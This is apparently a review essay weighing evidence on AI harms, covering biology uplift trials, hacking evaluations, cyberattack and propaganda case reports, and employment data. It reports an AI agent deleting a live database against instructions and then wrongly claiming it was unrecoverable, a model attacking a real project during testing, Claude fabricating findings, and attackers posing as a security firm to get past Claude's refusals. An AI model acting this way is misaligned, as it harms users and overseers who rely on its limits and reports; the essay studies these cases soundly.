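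Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems to solve on a computer. Some could use large language models (LLMs, the kind of AI behind chatbots) such as o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, and others had only the internet. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts without AI on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. The models often did better alone than with novices using them.

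*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on tasks that imitate the procedure for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%).

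This result does not rule out a large effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI either more than doubling the success rate or cutting it by three quarters. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 40% with AI and 19% without. With so few successes, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds.

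AI seemed to help with individual steps. In the AI group, 69% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% in the other group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group reached the stage. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with an uncertainty interval of 0.74 to 2.62. But finishing the whole sequence required success at every part. In the AI group, 53 people grew the cells and 12 assembled the DNA, but only four finished everything.

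Many biologists would blame tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn in a laboratory and can't easily get from text. Consistent with this, participants in both groups found YouTube more helpful than any single model. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) offer another explanation, that the models often gave wrong advice. They reexamined the participants' chats and notebooks for the DNA task. The original analysis had counted 56 people in the AI group as asking for the right materials, but the notebooks showed that only 29 of them had gone on to use both the right materials and the right method. Of those 29, 12 (41%) succeeded. Choosing the materials is work a computer can do, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the earlier models' mistakes.

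If all 60 people who requested materials had received and followed correct advice, and 41% had then succeeded, about 25 would have assembled the DNA instead of 12. With the same dropout afterwards, about eight would have completed the sequence instead of four. These estimates are probably too high, since the 29 who got that step right may have been the more able participants. But they suggest that the models' errors kept some people from succeeding, which supports the dependence claim for this kind of misuse, although phishing doesn't require comparable accuracy.

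Researchers disagree about how much protection remains once the advice is correct. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) argues that the simplest kinds of biological misuse need only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, takes the two trials as a sign that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. Both could be right, because a small uplift in the laboratory is not reassuring if the work is easier than people assume.

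Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested planning on a much larger scale. At Amazon, they had 527 non-experts write plans for imaginary chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) attacks, with or without help from an unreleased model. Experts graded the plans without knowing which ones were written with the model, and nobody carried out any of the plans. The researchers counted an improvement as material uplift only if it was statistically significant, covered at least a tenth of the rating scale, and appeared both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them.

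In biology, the experts rated 19% of the AI-assisted plans as containing expert-level instruction, but the plans didn't meet the standard for material uplift. Only the radiological plans did, and after Amazon changed the model's training and filters, a new test found no material uplift in radiological plans. The standard is strict, so it could have excluded smaller benefits. Still, the biology result shows that a model can give expert-level instructions without making a non-expert's plan much better than one written with a search engine.

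A large uplift in the laboratory might raise the danger of an outbreak by much less. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift from LLMs?* reports that forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be about twice as likely if a repeat of the laboratory trial found a fivefold uplift. This is only their judgement, but it makes sense if most people with the skill to cause an outbreak have no wish to.

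### Government tests of hacking

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, measures hacking ability partly with time horizons like METR's, usually at an 80% success rate. It limits how much text a model can process per task to keep results comparable. AISI estimated that, within this limit, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take human experts 16 minutes.

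In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months, which implies growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026, its estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months, which implies growth of nearly six times a year. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded the faster trend, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026). AISI couldn't tell whether this was a single jump or a new trend.

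A model with an 80% success rate on individual tasks would complete ten in a row at the first attempt only 11% of the time. AISI therefore learns more about serious hacking from its cyber ranges, simulated networks where a model must carry out a whole attack step by step. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 was the second model to complete one of these ranges. A newer version of Claude Mythos was the first to complete them all, according to The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations*.

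These models can clearly sustain a long attack, but the ranges don't require them to be very reliable. AISI points out that the simulated networks have no active defenders, defensive software or penalty for setting off an alarm. A model that makes a mistake can usually try again. On a well-guarded network, the same mistake might end the attack, so a hacker would need a far more reliable model. But a small organisation with no security staff may not be much better protected than the simulation. How reliable a model must be for hacking therefore depends on the victim's defences as well as on the attack.

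### Volunteers, old models and missing safeguards

The volunteers in these trials aren't criminals, which could bias the results in either direction. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues supplied the laboratory and the materials, which a real wrongdoer would have to obtain without attracting attention. But their participants, mostly undergraduates who had signed up for paid research, couldn't ask anybody for help or study the subject at home. A determined group could also pick its most able member and keep trying for years, while a trial's result is an average over everyone who volunteered.

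Novices are also bad at checking the model's work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues suggest that they may not know enough to recognise a wrong answer or ask the right follow-up question. A trained biologist could catch some of the errors and so get more out of the same model. Misuse therefore requires less accuracy from the model when the user has more expertise, just as an insurance office can use a worse system if it has good people to check the output. A trial that recruits only novices can't show how much a model would help somebody with more training.

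New models also come out faster than trials can be completed. The laboratory trial ran from June to August 2025, and its results appeared in February 2026. GPT-5 came out during the trial, and OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Astra. Findings of no effect go out of date faster than findings of a large effect. If a 2024 model could write phishing emails as well as an expert, a newer one probably can too, unless its developer has trained it to refuse. But a newer model might help a novice in a laboratory where a 2025 model failed, especially if the older model's mistakes were part of the problem.

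The comparison group is also becoming outdated. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues had to block AI summaries in search engines to create a group that used the internet without AI. Few people now search that way, so the trials measure how much AI has added to the older internet, which is less relevant to deciding whether to release one more model.

Safeguards differed between experiments. The models in the laboratory trial ran without the classifiers that normally block dangerous requests, and AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) states that the institute disables some safety filters for its hacking tests. These results show what a model could do for someone who bypassed its safeguards, so they may overstate what ordinary customers can get from it. But safeguards don't always make much difference. In the computer-based biology experiment, they were on, and 89.6% of participants still reported little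 difficulty getting the information they needed.

People who download an open-weight model can run it on their own computers and remove its safeguards. In tests up to February 2026, AISI found that these models trailed the leading ones in hacking by less than the 6 to 10 months it had measured in 2025. However, it doesn't assume that they will match the later jumps by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 as quickly. Testing a leading model with its safeguards off may therefore show roughly what wrongdoers will be able to do with freely available models within a year or so.

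## Case reports of misuse and of failure

The simulated networks in AISI's hacking tests have no active defenders, but real targets often do. In September 2025, Anthropic noticed a group using Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the attacks to hackers backed by the Chinese state and confirms that a handful succeeded. Cases like this show what criminals and spies choose to do with AI, but most public information about such cases comes from companies that sell AI or security.

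### Invented passwords

The hackers chose the targets and built a program that split each attack into small jobs. Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such work, so the hackers posed as employees of a security firm testing its clients' defences. Claude then mapped the networks, looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, tried out stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by its value to a spy. Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. People made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign, according to Anthropic, such as whether to move from scouting to breaking in. In one example, Claude worked on an intrusion for one to four hours, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

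The hackers' use of Claude was augmentation, because a person checked its work before the most important steps. They needed those checks because Claude often overstated its findings, reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Anthropic called these errors an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

Claude's fabrications slowed the hackers because they had to check its claims, and some claims are harder to check than others. Trying a password takes seconds, although a failed login might alert the victim. Finding out whether a document is really secret may take an analyst who knows the subject. The hackers still got into several organisations, and a spy may be satisfied with one ministry out of 30 targets. Anthropic doesn't explain why most of the attacks failed. Claude's mistakes, good defences and Anthropic's own bans could all have contributed,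 so the case can't show how many break-ins the mistakes prevented.

The day after publishing its announcement, Anthropic corrected the speed of the attack from "thousands of requests per second" to thousands of requests, often several per second. Only Anthropic has the full logs, so outsiders can't easily check its other estimates, including the 80% to 90% figure.

### Automatic checks

By the following year, some attackers had automated much of the checking. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes activity the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. It covers hacking, influence campaigns, surveillance, fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons and distillation, which means training one model on another's answers to copy its abilities.

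One Russian-speaking criminal had AI agents search for ways into companies' systems, with a workflow that retested each finding and kept only those that gave working access. With this filter, a password invented by an agent wastes a little computing time, but no person has to review it. The same criminal attacked about 30 AI companies in roughly four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model, and failed every time.

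Suspected members of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding money not to publish it, automatically tested stolen passwords and keys before using or selling them. In one theft, AI agents did nearly all the work of collecting more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours.

A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage automated a different check, using agents to monitor whether security products recognised its malware. If one did, the agents rewrote the malware until it went undetected, before the group used it again. A failed version set the group back very little, because it could keep trying before it approached a victim. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, and stole more than 300,000 identity records from a North African government body.

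These cases suggest that AI can help hackers without becoming much more truthful, provided they can check by computer which results are real. They also help explain why beginners seem to get more from AI in hacking than in the laboratory trial of virus-building skills. A novice may follow bad biology advice for weeks without noticing, but will know at once whether a hack has opened a database. Anthropic found that some operators didn't understand the networks they were stealing from and left the details to the AI. One French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, took about 140,000 records from a political campaign platform, including people's political opinions.

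Apart from one case of distillation, the attackers used Claude Haiku, Sonnet and Opus rather than Anthropic's strongest models, Fable and the Mythos models. Anthropic credits the safeguards on the stronger models, but it can count only the misuse it detects, and the most careful attackers may be the hardest to detect. The attackers still did serious damage without the most capable systems available.

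Anthropic also states that it chose the most notable and novel cases, which aren't typical. These cases show that such attacks are possible, but not how common they are or how often attackers give up because the AI doesn't work well enough.

### 832 banned accounts

A larger sample better shows what ordinary attackers want from AI. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious hacking between March 2025 and March 2026, and matches each account's activity to a standard catalogue of attack techniques.

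Two thirds of the accounts (560) used AI to develop malware. Only 54 (6.5%) used it for lateral movement, moving from one computer to another inside a network after breaking in. This may be because attackers can safely test malware on their own computers, while a mistake inside the victim's network may set off an alarm. It could also be because Anthropic bans most hackers while they are still preparing, so few get as far as lateral movement with Claude.

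Guru and colleagues also gave each account a risk score. The share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second. The researchers acknowledge that better detection may have contributed. It could account for the whole rise if Anthropic had become about two and a half times better at catching the riskier accounts relative to the others. They also point out that attackers more often used techniques that imply the attacker was already inside a network, such as automated data theft. That supports a real change in behaviour, though better detection of riskier accounts would also turn up more of those techniques.

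The scores add together the attacker's apparent threat, the AI's contribution and the actual or potential impact, so an account whose user built malware but never used it can still score highly. Guru and colleagues chose addition because they want to notice such users before there is a victim. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to watch, but it means the rise from 33% to 56% doesn't measure a rise in harm.

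### Fast, noisy and often successful

In November 2026, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) announced that attacks by AI agents had crossed "a significant threshold". *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* (Otto, 2026) reports that the hackers used a system called exploit_agent, and that such tools give up stealth for speed and leave obvious traces. Google also described an agent that wrote and launched attacks without human input, using flaws for which software makers had already issued fixes (Markovic, 2026, *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits*). A year earlier, Anthropic had described invented credentials as an obstacle to full autonomy, but Google had now found attacks that needed no human decisions, at least against victims who hadn't updated their software.

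The UK government's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reached a similar view that month in *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports its main findings. AI-assisted attacks had risen markedly since September, but none of the weaknesses they exploited were new. Criminals were using agent programs that security firms had built to test their clients' defences, along with cheap open models or access bought from illegal resellers. The NCSC thought basic precautions could prevent nearly everything it had seen.

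The agency wrote that the agents' tools offered nothing a typical attacker couldn't already get, but also that the agents gave attackers more capability. Both statements can be true because the agents can use ordinary tools on many more targets in less time. An unprotected server that might have gone unnoticed for years is now easy to find, so organisations that used to be safe because nobody bothered to look are now at risk.

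The finding that attackers use no new weaknesses applies to the incidents the NCSC saw. Anthropic describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that ran agents around the clock to look for unknown flaws and found more than a dozen possible ones in a month. *Google Issues Ominous Warning* (Kidwai, 2026) reports that attackers exploited over 20 previously unknown flaws in August 2026, compared with an average of eight per month a year earlier. That count covers all attackers, so it doesn't show how many of the flaws AI helped them find.

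Several sources agree that the automated attacks are noisy, meaning they are likely to trigger alerts. This helps a victim only if someone notices the alerts and can respond in time. In one ShinyHunters case, an attacker went from a single stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports another case in which attackers planned, built and carried out a mass theft of passwords in less than six hours. Security staff who review alerts only in the morning would see a midnight alert after such an attack had finished. Noise is a bigger problem for a spy who wants to read a ministry's email for two years, because the spy has to stay undetected the whole time.

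Errors therefore seem to protect well-defended organisations more than others. The attackers the NCSC described also used noisy tools, yet some of their attacks caused downtime and others gave them a foothold in a network (Faisal, 2026, *UK Cyber Agency Warns of 'Marked Rise' in AI-Driven Attacks*).

### Sloppy attacks

*2026: The Year of AI Slop* (2026), published in December by Proofpoint, which sells email security, argues that attacks made with AI are much sloppier than the warnings about them suggest. *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (Coker, 2026) reports examples that Selena Larson, a Proofpoint researcher, gave at a conference the month before. Her team often finds AI-written malware that doesn't run, or that does something different from what its code comments describe. One gang used to send convincing emails in the name of US government agencies, but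 since it adopted AI, its messages often don't match their subject lines or attachments, and some are blank. Other attackers had AI write code to exploit flaws in a web browser, and the code was so faulty and noisy that defenders could easily spot it.

Larson concludes that AI has made many attacks less effective, but it may still have increased the total number of victims. A blank email prevents one crime, but the time saved on writing may allow dozens more. Suppose a gang used to write 1,000 emails a month by hand and fooled 2% of the recipients, or 20 people. With AI, it sends 20,000 worse emails and fools 0.5%, or 100 people. These numbers are invented, but Larson agrees that AI has increased the speed and scale of attacks.

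Proofpoint's sample probably overstates the sloppiness as well. Analysts can easily recognise a broken program with odd comments as AI-written, but they may never count a good AI-written email as AI because it looks like a good human one. A month before Larson's talk, Proofpoint itself warned that AI-made phishing evades familiar detection methods, according to The Hacker News' *Generative AI Is Erasing Behavioral Tells, Weakening Behavior-Only Detection, Proofpoint Reports* (2026). The same article presents the company's own way of catching such emails. The claims of sloppiness and of evasion could both be true of different emails, but the warning about evasion is more useful for selling a new product.

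Anthropic and Google have commercial interests too. Google sells threat intelligence, and Anthropic argues that Claude's hacking skills make it crucial for defence. Publishing embarrassing cases can still make a company more credible, since Anthropic could have kept quiet about its own model's part in a spying campaign. The NCSC, which has no product to sell, expects in its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), that AI will increase attackers' speed, scale and efficiency without fundamentally changing their goals. Larson and Anthropic both describe something similar, though with different emphasis.

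### Propaganda with little AI in it

AI models can be persuasive when volunteers agree to talk to them, but two real influence campaigns, one from Russia and one from Iran, seem to have used them mostly for office work. OpenAI's *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (October 2026) describes both campaigns.

The Russian operators ran a fake research centre in Latin America, mainly to damage Ukraine's reputation there. Its local employees apparently didn't know whom they were working for, and much of what the centre published was their own research, according to Antoniuk's *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (2026). The operators used ChatGPT to make fake leaked documents, and some of their claims spread far enough that officials denied them. But according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front"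 Influence Operations* (2026), they used ChatGPT mainly to write reports to their superiors. In most cases, OpenAI didn't see them use its models to create material for the campaign.

OpenAI put the operation in Category 5, the highest rating it has given to a campaign it disrupted. So the most successful campaign it is known to have disrupted used AI for rather little of its propaganda. Some of the evidence for that success comes from the operators themselves. *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (Huo, 2026) describes how they used the chatbot to update their bosses, to whom they had a reason to exaggerate. The official denials are better evidence because the operators didn't write them.

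The Straits Times' *OpenAI says Iran, Russia influence ops busted* (2026) reports that the Iranian campaign invented seven Western journalists and placed nearly 100 articles under their names. The campaign also used AI to produce social media comments, which seem to have attracted little attention. Editors who published the articles gave the campaign an audience that the comments lacked.

A more reliable model would have changed little in either campaign. Drafting a memo or inventing a leaked letter doesn't require a perfectly accurate system, and greater accuracy wouldn't have brought the comments readers. It isn't clear how much smaller the Russian campaign would have been without ChatGPT. Its operators would still have had a fake centre, unwitting staff and false stories, so attributing the whole campaign to AI would exaggerate the harm AI caused.

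### Failures nobody intended

AI can also do damage that nobody intended. In July 2025, the software investor Jason Lemkin was building a program with an AI agent from the company Replit. The agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies, even though Lemkin had told it not to change anything without permission. It then told him, wrongly, that the data couldn't be restored. Lemkin was able to recover it, but someone less experienced might have believed the agent and lost the data permanently.

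In March 2024, the news outlet The Markup asked New York City's chatbot for business owners about local law. The chatbot answered that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing assistance. All three are illegal in the city. The Markup's test doesn't show that anyone followed the advice. If an employer had, the workers would have lost tips and might never have learned that a chatbot was involved.

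The customer in the Replit case found the damage himself, complained in public and had other companies to choose from. Replit's chief executive apologised within days and promised to keep live data separate from test data. After the errors in New York's chatbot became known, the city added warnings but left it online. Two cases are weak evidence, but they fit the idea that a supplier repairs a system faster when the person harmed is also the paying customer.

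An incident in July 2026 was different because the AI was doing something difficult rather well. AISI was testing a model's hacking ability, with internet access enabled and safeguards against hacking disabled, when the model took hostile action against a real software project. AISI found no resulting harm. Nobody had asked the model to attack outsiders, so this wasn't misuse in the usual sense, and making the model better at completing tasks would hardly have helped. The people at risk were volunteers or developers elsewhere who had never agreed to take part, and their safety depended as much on how AISI set up the experiment as on the model.

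### AI that doesn't work as a social harm

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (2022), Raji, Kumar and colleagues argue that researchers, journalists and politicians too often assume that an AI product works and go straight to asking whether its use is ethical. Many products don't work, and their failures often harm people other than the buyers.

Their classification covers impossible tasks, poor engineering, failures after release and false claims about what a product can do. One impossible task is predicting from someone's face whether they will commit a crime. If the face doesn't contain that information, more training can't make the prediction accurate. The deleted database fits under poor engineering, since an agent that can erase live data without permission lacks a basic safety feature. The New York chatbot gave wrong answers to the questions the city had built it to answer, and the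 city overstated what it could do by presenting it as a source of guidance.

Raji and colleagues say that paying attention to whether algorithms work is a necessary first step towards protecting people from algorithmic harm. Their reasoning is nearly the opposite of Soares's, though the conclusion sounds similar, because they think unreliable AI already affects who gains and who loses. Workers lose income when their employers follow bad legal advice from an AI system, and benefit claimants lose income when a faulty program flags them for fraud. The claim that social harms depend on AI first being reliable can't cover harms like these, because a more reliable system would cause fewer of them.

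They also differ on the remedy. Making powerful AI controllable depends on research succeeding, while the operator of a chatbot that gives illegal advice can switch it off immediately. Consumer protection and product liability law, which Raji and colleagues recommend using, can hold a seller responsible for a broken product before anyone knows how to build a better one.

One objection is that the problem will solve itself because buyers will abandon products that don't work. This is plausible for a programming tool, but much less so for a system that an agency uses on people who can't go elsewhere. Another objection is that some systems do more harm when they work. Anthropic's 2026 cases include surveillance systems for identifying and monitoring dissidents. If such a system is inaccurate, some dissidents will escape it, but the police may question bystanders instead. Greater accuracy would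 shift the harm from bystanders to dissidents, and might increase it.

Raji and colleagues wrote before ChatGPT, mostly about systems with one declared purpose. Whether a general system works is harder to judge, because its maker can always reply that the user asked it to do something it wasn't meant for. A maker that warns "this chatbot may make mistakes" leaves the user to check the answer, but someone who asks a chatbot about the rules on tips may be asking because they can't judge the answer themselves.

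### Counting incidents

Existing databases can't supply a reliable count of incidents, which would help to show whether misuse or malfunction does more damage. The AI Incident Database collects reports of harm, largely from the press. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* used it to count 233 incidents for 2024, 56% more than for 2023. That can't be close to the true total, because the FBI's complaint centre alone counted 19 times that number of investment-fraud complaints that mentioned AI. The two counts aren't directly comparable, though, since hundreds of complaints may be about one gang's fraud, which a database would enter once.

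The rise of 56% is also hard to interpret. If people used AI twice as much in 2024 as in 2023, incidents per use fell. The count may also have risen because journalists became more interested in AI or the database's editors became more thorough. Nobody has a good figure for how many uses could have gone wrong, so the count can't be converted into a failure rate.

The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor that draws on news coverage and summarises it with AI. One entry, *AI Agents Enable Rapid Credential Theft and Data Extortion in Cyberattacks* (2026), describes attacks around the world in 2025 and 2026 and is based on an article about a Google threat report. A single entry can therefore cover many attacks, while one widely reported chatbot error may have its own entry. The threat report, the newspaper articles about it and the database entry all depend on what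 Google's researchers saw and decided to publish, so they aren't three separate pieces of evidence.

Both databases are more likely to include events that a journalist can describe, with a date, a victim and a system to blame, such as the deletion of a database. They probably leave out a waiter who loses tips because of advice that the employer never mentions, or a bookkeeper whom a firm doesn't hire because its software now does the work.

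## Employment and income data

When a firm uses AI instead of hiring a bookkeeper, nobody files an incident report, but payroll records will show the change if enough firms do the same. If AI has already reduced employment or pay, it did so while systems were still error-prone, so those losses did not depend on AI first being reliable and safe. If the recent changes have other causes, they are not evidence against the claim that AI's social harms depend on reliability and safety, because the harm may not have begun.

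### How firms use unreliable agents

For *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) asked people who build AI agents how they make the agents good enough to use. Between April and November 2025, they interviewed 20 teams for 30 to 90 minutes each and collected 306 responses to an online survey. Their main results come from the 86 respondents whose agents were in regular use or in a pilot. Every question was optional, so some percentages are based on only 30 to 70 answers.

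Reliability was the biggest problem. When respondents named their top priority, 38% chose core technical performance, which includes reliability, compared with 17% for compliance and 3% for governance. Yet firms were already using these agents, because they had limited what the agents could do. About 68% of the agents took at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% took fewer than five. In 16 of the 20 interviewed teams, people had laid out the sequence of tasks in advance. One agent that helps clinicians get approval from insurers always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews medical necessity, then identifies risks. Another investigates software failures but can only write a report, and an engineer makes the repair. About half of the agents serve the firm's own employees, who can catch a mistake before a customer sees it.

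Agents are much more dependable on short tasks, because every extra step is another chance to fail. Checking their output still takes staff time, and 74% of respondents relied on people to do it. Even so, 72% had built their agents partly to reduce the hours people spend on tasks, and interviewed teams reported that an agent taking several minutes was still ten times as fast as a person. Firms can therefore save labour with agents they don't trust to work alone. This doesn't necessarily mean that anybody lost a job, because some of the teams used agents where they were short of staff.

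Pan and colleagues recruited participants mainly through conferences, an online course and their own professional networks, and they studied only agents that had reached users. The sample leaves out teams that gave up because their agent was too unreliable, so the study shows how firms cope with unreliability but not how often it makes them give up. Today's models can work for much longer than those of 2025, and some firms have probably relaxed their limits. But upgrading the model doesn't always improve the agent. One team kept old models running alongside new ones because an upgrade could break a workflow built around the old model's behavior.

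### How many people use AI at work

About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures that Fortune reported in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). The share is above 60% among computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (2026) found that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year and 16% use it daily. The Census and Gallup figures differ partly because the Census Bureau counts firms and Gallup counts employees. Most firms are small, so a large company that adopts AI adds only one firm to the Census count but thousands of people to Gallup's. Some employees also use chatbots without their employers' knowledge.

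Few firms have gained much from AI yet. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, 37% of companies reported any effect on operating profit, the same as in its previous survey. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, by the US central bank economists Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), found that adoption was growing rapidly but most firms used AI lightly or not at all. In the Chinese news article *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* ("Has AI really raised productivity?") by 冯 (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman estimates that perhaps a tenth of firms have worked out how to get large productivity gains from AI, while others have become less productive for now because they have hired people to experiment with it.

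Light use of AI limits how many jobs it can have replaced by doing the work, but employers could still have declined to hire many people because of what they think AI will soon do.

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The best-known evidence of job losses comes from *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), which uses records from ADP, a US payroll company. Its main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 to June 2026 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The paper ranks occupations by how easily a language model could do their tasks and divides them into five groups. It compares workers aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed groups, which include software developers and customer service staff, with workers of the same age in the other three.

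From November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, to June 2026, employment of young workers fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and rose by about 10% in the others. Their employment in the exposed occupations is now 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as in the others (89 workers instead of 110 for every 100 in 2022). The same calculation gave 15% in July 2025.

Experienced workers in the exposed occupations show no such gap. This is evidence against explanations such as a general slump in demand for software, which should affect older programmers too. Workers under 26 make up less than a tenth of the sample, so their losses barely affect the total. Across all ages, employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations grew by about 4%, compared with 6% overall.

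This gap opened because employers hired fewer young people, not because they dismissed more of them. Young workers in the most exposed occupations became less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and this decline was no smaller than the one among young workers in the least exposed occupations.

The gap's increase from 15% to 19% could mean that better models are displacing more people, but it could also result from a single cut in hiring early in 2023. People hired before such a cut stay in the 22-to-25 group until they turn 26, so its full effect takes about four years to appear. The gap would therefore have kept widening even if employers had never cut hiring again.

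Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used Anthropic's data on how people use Claude in each occupation. Anthropic separates conversations in which the user hands over a task from those in which the user works through it with Claude. Users may still check a task they have handed over, so the first category isn't the same as unchecked automation. Young people's employment fell in occupations where handing over tasks is common, but was flat or rising where working through them with Claude is common. This is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, since it isn't obvious why interest rates would hurt only the occupations in which people delegate tasks to a chatbot.

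### What else could explain the gap

Factors other than AI may have affected young workers' employment. US interest rates began to rise in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT's release, and technology companies had hired too many people during the pandemic. Remote work may have made it harder to train juniors, and this generation may have learned less while schools and universities were closed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were alike in other respects. The table gives the estimated difference in employment growth between the fifths of occupations most and least exposed to AI, for workers aged 22 to 25.

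| What the estimate allows for | Difference in growth, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Nothing | −17.9 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 |
| Remote work | −15.2 |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9.1 |
| All three | −8.0 |

Interest rates explain almost none of the difference. But the measure of sensitivity to rates uses data from before 2020 and mostly reflects industries that make goods, so it may miss how the 2022 rate increases affected offices. Leaving out technology firms or computing occupations changes the result very little.

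Education is the most serious alternative explanation. Controlling for it halves the estimate, and controlling for all three factors makes the estimate statistically indistinguishable from zero. It is hard to say which figure is right. If graduates are doing worse for reasons unconnected with AI, the smaller figure is better. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn from textbooks, controlling for education removes part of AI's own effect. Education can't be the whole explanation, though, because among occupations with few graduates, young people's employment still fell in those most exposed to AI and grew in those least exposed.

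The decline in exposed occupations also began in mid-2020, more than two years before ChatGPT, after they had done unusually well in the pandemic. From that peak, the most exposed occupations lost about 30 points relative to the least exposed. Roughly 13 of those points only reversed the pandemic boom. The other 17 took exposed occupations below their relative position in 2018 and 2019, and most of that fall came after interest rates had stopped rising.

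A larger doubt is that ADP's sample overrepresents large firms and exposed occupations. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap was 13.2 points in ADP's sample but 2.2 points in the American Community Survey, a large government survey. The survey estimate's 95% confidence interval ran from a 5.5-point gap to a small gain for the exposed occupations. If the national figure is right, young Americans had lost far less by 2024 than the payroll records suggest.

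Some government data do support the payroll study. The Census Bureau's *Graduating into Disruption* (2026) found that new graduates with the most AI-exposed degrees were initially 5 percentage points less likely to have a job and earned 13% less, partly because they moved into lower-paying sectors. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found hardly any difference in base pay. Both findings can be right, because an accounting graduate who takes a job in a shop earns less even if accountants' pay hasn't changed.

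In other government research, Highfill and Samuels (2026), of the US Bureau of Economic Analysis, found nearly the opposite. They associate AI with a shift towards younger and less educated workers, though their results weakened under different assumptions about when AI became widespread. Brookings, a US research institute, reviewed the evidence and judged it inconclusive and claims of harm to particular groups premature. That seems slightly too sceptical about the payroll study. Brynjolfsson and colleagues clearly show that something happened to young workers at these firms, though they don't claim to have shown that AI caused it.

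### Danish firms with and without chatbots

Comparing firms that use AI with firms that don't is a fairly direct way to test its role. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, did this in Denmark, where researchers can link survey answers to official records of everybody's jobs and pay. In late 2024, they surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in 11 occupations exposed to AI, including accountants, journalists, software developers and office clerks. They then compared changes in earnings and hours between chatbot users and non-users, and between workplaces that encouraged chatbot use and those that didn't.

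"Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects" found almost no difference in earnings or hours between workers who used chatbots and those who didn't. The estimates are precise enough to rule out average effects of more than 2% in either direction two years after ChatGPT's release, even for people who used chatbots every day.

At workplaces that had their own chatbot, provided training and encouraged use, 93% of workers had used a chatbot and 19% reported saving more than an hour a day. Most users spent the time they saved on other tasks. About 17% of users at workplaces with at least one of these measures had entirely new tasks. Some of these tasks, such as checking what the AI wrote, exist because the systems aren't reliable.

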